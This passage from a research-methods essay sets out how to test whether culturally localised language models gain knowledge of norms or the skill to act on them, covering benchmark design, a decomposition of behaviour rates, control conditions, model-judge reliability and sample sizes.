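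The scenes could follow the design of *NORMCRAFT*, which turned each norm into one scene in which the person has yet to act, one in which they follow the norm and one in which they break it. The unfinished scene would suit the last two forms, and the two finished scenes would suit the breach form. As in the taarof benchmark, the custom should not apply in about 30% of the scenes, so that a model can't pass by being modest everywhere.

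Recognising a breach involves two judgements, and a single answer can confuse them. In *NormAd* (2024), for example, the possible answers about someone's behaviour are yes, no and neither. "Neither" should mean that the norm attached to the story does not apply to it, but the prompt doesn't explain this. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, therefore asked seven models separately whether the norm applied and whether the behaviour conformed to it. They scored each judgement with

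J = share of one kind of case classified correctly + share of the other kind classified correctly − 1,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. With the norm in the prompt, the models averaged 0.63 on whether it applied and 0.88 on conformity. With only the country's name, they averaged 0.05 and 0.53. The first drop was partly inevitable, since nobody can say whether a rule applies without seeing it.

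The five small models also mixed up the two questions. Even with the norm in the prompt, they answered "does not apply" more often when the behaviour broke the norm than when it followed it, by 38 percentage points on average. The two frontier models did not do this when the norm was in the prompt. A small localised model might therefore seem better at spotting breaches only because it has stopped confusing the questions. A second step in the breach form, which supplies the rule and asks each question separately, would show whether this had happened.

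*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) provides a working example of the dialogue form. The model being tested has a practical goal and up to four turns with a simulated partner, who lets it succeed only if it observes a norm that the instructions never mention. The partner can reveal the norm, which happened in 8% of the 60 successful conversations that Liu and colleagues checked, so an experimenter has to search the transcripts for hints.

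### Splitting the difference in behaviour

Let k be the share of norms that a model can state. Let a1 be the rate at which it acts on norms it can state, and a0 the rate at which it behaves fittingly when it cannot state the norm. Its overall rate of fitting behaviour is

B = k·a1 + (1 − k)·a0.

When two factors both change, the change in their product equals the change in the first times the average of the second, plus the average of the first times the change in the second. With Δ for the localised model's value minus the base model's, and "mean" for the average of the two models,

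Δ(k·a1) = Δk·mean a1 + mean k·Δa1

Δ((1 − k)·a0) = −Δk·mean a0 + (1 − mean k)·Δa0.

Adding the two lines gives

ΔB = Δk·(mean a1 − mean a0) + mean k·Δa1 + (1 − mean k)·Δa0.

The first term is the part of the difference due to knowing more norms. The second is the part due to acting more often on known norms, and the third is the part due to behaving better where the model cannot state the norm. Demographers use the same method to split a difference in death rates into a part due to age structure and a part due to mortality at each age.

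| Invented example | k | a1 | a0 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.340 |
| Localised model | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.552 |

The localised model behaves fittingly in 21.2 percentage points more of the dialogues. The three terms are

- knowledge: 0.02 × (0.525 − 0.25) = 0.0055
- acting on known norms: 0.71 × 0.25 = 0.1775
- behaviour without a stated norm: 0.29 × 0.10 = 0.0290.

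Knowledge accounts for less than 3% of the total. The rest may not all be skill, because a1 would also rise if the localised model merely defaulted to an Iranian setting, or if the judge liked its manner. The third term is also ambiguous. It may reflect luck, general tact of the kind that helped models in *CultureForest*, or real competence that can't be stated as a rule.

Errors in measuring k can also make knowledge look like skill. Suppose localisation raises the share of norms a model truly knows from 50% to 70% and changes nothing else, with a1 at 0.60 and a0 at 0.20. Behaviour then improves by 8 points. If the experimenter measures knowledge with four-option questions, the model guesses correctly on a quarter of the norms it doesn't know, and the measured k rises from 0.625 to 0.775. Lucky guesses make up a smaller share of the norms counted as known after localisation, so the measured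 a1 rises from 0.52 to 0.56. The formula then wrongly attributes 36% of the improvement to acting on known norms. Asking each question in several wordings and requiring free-text answers would reduce this error.

### Three further conditions

In the standard condition, the dialogue contains only indirect clues to the country, such as names, as in some of CAPRI's conversations. The next condition names the country. Suppose that the base model's a1 then rises from 0.40 to 0.62 and nothing else changes. Its behaviour rate becomes

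0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.494,

and the localised model's advantage shrinks from 0.212 to 0.058. About 73% of the original advantage has gone, which means that the base model could already do most of what the localised model did but did not assume Iran. Of what remains, knowledge supplies 0.008, acting on known norms 0.021 and behaviour without a stated norm 0.029. The supposed skill advantage on known norms has fallen from 0.178 to 0.021.

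In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), naming the country raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on cultural questions but lowered GPT-5's, so the experimenter has to run this condition on every model in the comparison. Researchers with access to the weights could also replace the sentence that names the country with a steering vector.

A further condition gives both models the norm as well as the country. If the localised model did better because it had learned the norm, its advantage should then disappear. The instructions for writing rules in *NormAd* forbid any reference to a place, religion or festival, so an experimenter can add the rule with or without the country and measure the effect of each.

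A defender of the knowledge explanation could object that a one-sentence norm leaves out details the model might have learned from local text, such as when the custom lapses between close friends or how far to go with a superior. The prompt could supply the norm in stages, first the bare rule, then its exceptions, then a full page of guidance with examples. If the advantage shrinks at every stage, it probably came from knowing facts. If it levels off well above zero, the result would resemble Ryle's example of a bad player who stays bad however many truths he is told. The dialogues have to be difficult, because the general-purpose models in *The Culture Within* did so well with the country and the true norm in the prompt that a more skilful model had little room to do better.

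The final condition repeats the test with norms from a second culture, such as Japan for a model localised to Iran. A pleasant general style should help there too, but knowledge of Iran should not. A model that assumes the setting is Iran may even do worse than its base model when the clues to Japan are weak.

The next table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. "Better", "same" and "worse" compare the localised model with its base model, except in the last row.

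| Condition | Knowledge | Skill | Default | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the norm | Better | Same | Same | Same |
| Dialogue with indirect clues | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Dialogue, country named | Better | Better | Same | Better |
| Dialogue, country named and norm supplied | Same | Better | Same | Better |
| Second culture, indirect clues | Same | Same | Same or worse | Better |
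| Second culture, country named | Same | Same | Same | Better |
| Control compared with base, dialogue | Same | Same | Same | Better |

The second row, the comparison most studies make, cannot distinguish the explanations. The prediction of no advantage in a second culture holds only if the two cultures differ on the norms being tested. Iranian and Chinese guests may both refuse a gift at first, so a model that has learned Iranian scripts could do well on a Chinese test item about refusing gifts.

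Several explanations will probably hold at once, so the sizes of the differences matter more than their direction. The drop in the advantage when the prompt names the country estimates how much the default contributes. The further drop when the prompt supplies the norm estimates how much knowledge contributes. Any advantage that also appears in the second culture, or in the control, is probably style, and the remainder is the best estimate of skill. These subtractions assume that the effects add up, which may not be true. For example, a model that does not know a norm gains nothing from learning which country it is in.

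### Testing whether the learning transfers

Even an advantage that remains under all these conditions could come from memorised exchanges. The simplest check is to test familiar norms in new situations. Liu and colleagues let small models keep written notes on the norms they had inferred from earlier conversations, then tested them on new scenes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the notes raised the score by 0.12 for one model and 0.06 for another. A similar test would show whether a model that learned to play down praise at the office also does so at a wedding.

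Invented norms are a stronger test, because a model cannot have read about them. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made up or adapted 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing "because" with the nonsense word "brimble". A group of agents followed a rule without stating it, and shared their reasoning on exam questions only with a newcomer that also followed it. Newcomers that had only a record of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a frontier model. Adding a component designed to infer norms helped, though unevenly.

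Newcomers that learned the rule also tended to copy the group's irrelevant habits. In one group the rule was to include a particular symbol, but the agents also habitually used another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". One newcomer described the norm as requiring all four. This copying continued when Wynn and colleagues penalised it. A test with invented norms should therefore include some habits that nobody enforces, and subtract the rate at which a model copies them from the rate at which it follows the norm.

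Lv and colleagues attribute localised models' success to heuristics for a particular culture, so their claim does not predict any advantage with invented norms. If a localised model beat both its base model and the control on these norms, it would have gained a more general ability to pick up customs.

Reversed norms can test whether a model's social behaviour is only habit. Liu and colleagues rewrote 15 scenes around norms such as paying respect to children instead of seniors, with the other character's culture unknown. With notes, Gemma 4 E4B's score rose from −0.42 to −0.03, so it adapted to some extent. An Iranian model that defers to elders purely from habit should follow such a norm less well than its base model does, while a model with flexible social judgement should follow it about as well as its base.

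An experimenter who controls the training data can also remove particular scripts from it, and should choose which ones at random. A quarter of the norms would appear in the training data only as descriptions, a quarter only in dialogues, a quarter in both forms, and a quarter not at all. All the comparisons would then be made within one model, so differences in size, fluency or house style could not confound them. The base model will already know some of the norms, but random assignment spreads those roughly evenly across the four groups.

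If dialogues improved behaviour more than descriptions did, without improving the model's ability to state the norms, that would be direct evidence for the skill explanation. Any improvement on norms in the last group would have to come from something more general, such as a changed default, a better style or transfer from related scripts.

### Native speakers and model judges

Someone has to decide whether Reza's reply was fitting, and language models are unreliable at this. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh searched 1,050 long answers for cultural and linguistic errors. No model judge found more than 48% of the errors they found. The model judges were more likely to miss errors of association than errors of fact. For example, a story might describe jasmine as a pleasant smell in an Indonesian city, although Indonesians associate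 it with funerals.

*CURE* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its judge's scores for cultural reasoning correlated with those of three trained annotators at between 0.72 and 0.81. The tasks differ, since the annotators in *CURE* scored whole answers against fixed criteria, while the judges in *JuICE* had to find the errors themselves.

Agreement between model judges and human raters also varies between communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), five model judges' scores for Hausa stories correlated with Hausa raters' scores at 0.67 to 0.80. For AmaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A judge that works for one culture therefore must be checked again for each new one, including the second culture in this design.

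The percentage of answers on which a judge and a human agree can make the judge look more reliable than it is. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a Gemini judge and a human annotator gave the same score to 60% of answers on one scale. Yet the judge's average score was 0.57 and the annotator's was 0.05, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.11, where 1 is perfect. The annotator gave almost every answer the lowest score, so a judge could often agree without telling good answers from bad. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement for this reason.

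Average ratings can look accurate even when individual verdicts are poor. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of the same 300 replies. The correlations ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference, and were substantially higher when the ratings were averaged for each model. Averages are enough to rank models, but the decomposition needs a verdict on every dialogue, because a1 and a0 depend on which norms the model can state. Random errors in judging also make effects look smaller. If a judge gets 10% of cases wrong in each direction, a true rise of 0.25 in a1 looks like 0.20.

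A judge model can answer a narrow question, such as "Did Reza play down the praise?", more easily than a broad one, such as "Was the reply culturally apt?" GPT-4 answered narrow questions of this kind about taarof replies. The choice of judge still matters. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, people accepted 92% of verdicts from Gemma 4 31B and 73% from Qwen3 32B.

Native speakers can correct a judge without rating everything. They rate a random sample of the replies, and the experimenter calculates

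corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies + (native rate − judge's rate on the shared sample).

If the judge passes 60% of all replies, but on the shared sample it passes 62% and native speakers pass 50%, the corrected rate is 48%, which is 60% minus the 12-point gap. The experimenter should calculate this separately for each model and condition, because the judge may overrate one model's style more than another's. The judge should not be one of the models being tested, as it was in FACET, or have written any of the training dialogues.

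### Length, format and fluency

*CURE* examined 78 answers on which its judge and annotators strongly disagreed, and found that length had been mistaken for coherence in 24% of them. The dialogue form limits this problem if the instructions ask every model for one or two spoken sentences without lists. If a model still writes more, its replies should be analysed both as written and after shortening.

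Fluency is harder to control. *JuICE* used another model to remove grammatical mistakes from the answers before native speakers saw them, so that the mistakes would not dominate the ratings. An experimenter could do the same with the base model's Persian, but the rewriting might also correct a wrong form of address, which is part of what the test measures. Native speakers should compare a sample of replies before and after rewriting to check that only the grammar changed. If it did, and the localised model's advantage disappears, the raters were probably responding to fluency.

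### Contested norms, leaks and caricature

Native speakers do not always agree about their own customs. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, agreement between raters, on a scale up to 1, was 0.81 for Hausa but only 0.33 for Xichangana. Havaldar and colleagues handled disagreement by accepting a range of replies, but three raters per country are too few to establish that range. If 60% of a population hold a norm, three randomly chosen people will all endorse it about 22% of the time, making it look universal. With 20 raters, an observed endorsement rate of 80% still has a margin of error of about 18 points, but that is small enough to separate widely accepted norms from evenly contested ones.

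The raters should first play the scenes themselves, since what people do can differ from what they endorse. Norms with broad support can go into the decomposition. For contested norms, the experimenter can compare the spread of a model's replies over many runs with the spread of people's replies.

Published test items may already be in a model's training data. *NORMCRAFT* kept all the scenes made from one norm statement in either the training set or the test set, but related norms, worded as different statements, could still appear in both. A localised model's developer may also have collected local etiquette tests with the rest of the training data. New scenes, written after the model's release and kept private, are the best protection. If the localised model's advantage is much larger on published scenes than on new ones for the same norms, leakage is a likely reason.

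A model can also pass by writing a caricature, such as an Iranian character who refuses everything and recites poetry. The risk is greatest in the condition that names the country, because Veselovsky and colleagues got more stereotypical stories when they named it. If a lenient judge passes such replies, the base model will seem to catch up, and the default explanation will look better supported than it is. Native speakers should therefore rate caricature separately from correctness. They should also screen the scenes. Liu and colleagues had people from the relevant cultures check 100 scenes. They judged 96% plausible but only 90% free of stereotypes, and many of the flagged scenes concerned women's roles in Japan.

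### How many norms and models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to compare two models on the same test:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score on one question varies between attempts, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per question. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the first factor is about 7.85. In Miller's example, with ω² = 1/9 and no variation between attempts, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions.

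Dialogues vary a good deal between attempts. With Miller's illustrative value of 1/6 for each model's variation, the formula gives the following numbers of norms for the invented example:

| Difference to detect | One dialogue per norm | Ten dialogues per norm |
|---|---|---|
| 21.2 points (indirect clues) | 78 | 26 |
| 10 points | 349 | 114 |
| 5.8 points (country named) | 1,037 | 337 |

A study large enough to detect the original advantage could therefore be far too small to measure what remains of it once the prompt names the country. The sample size in this calculation is the number of norms, not the number of scenes. The taarof benchmark has 450 scenarios but only 30 types of taarof, so a convincing test has to cover many areas of social life. Comparing two cultures takes even more norms. Each culture has its own set, and the uncertainty from both sets adds up, so each culture needs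 about twice as many norms for the same precision.

Treating related scenes as independent makes results look more certain than they are. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. It resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, and the equivalent here would be to resample whole norms with all their scenes. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates this kind of resampling and corrects for multiple comparisons. For comparing more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single statistical model that allows for related questions.

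The skill explanation also requires evidence that the localised model and its base know about equally many norms. The experimenter needs an equivalence test for this, with a limit set beforehand on what counts as equal, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that the models are equal. In the invented example, a difference of 5 points in k would change behaviour by only about 1.4 points, so 5 points is a reasonable limit. Suppose that the localised model can state 2 percentage points more of the norms, and that the two models differ on 12% of the norms in total. With 300 norms, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points, slightly past the limit. With 400 norms, it runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so the experimenter can call the models equivalent.

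Before relying on this procedure, the experimenter should test it on cases with known answers. It should show no difference between two sets of replies from the same model, and a large difference, mostly in a1, for a version of Llama 3 trained directly on taarof.

These calculations concern one localised model and its base. A claim about localised models in general needs many pairs, and testing more norms cannot make up for having too few pairs. If the advantage averages 10 points and varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, about ten pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The pairs should come from different developers and languages, because several models made from the same base with the same data would provide little more evidence than one.
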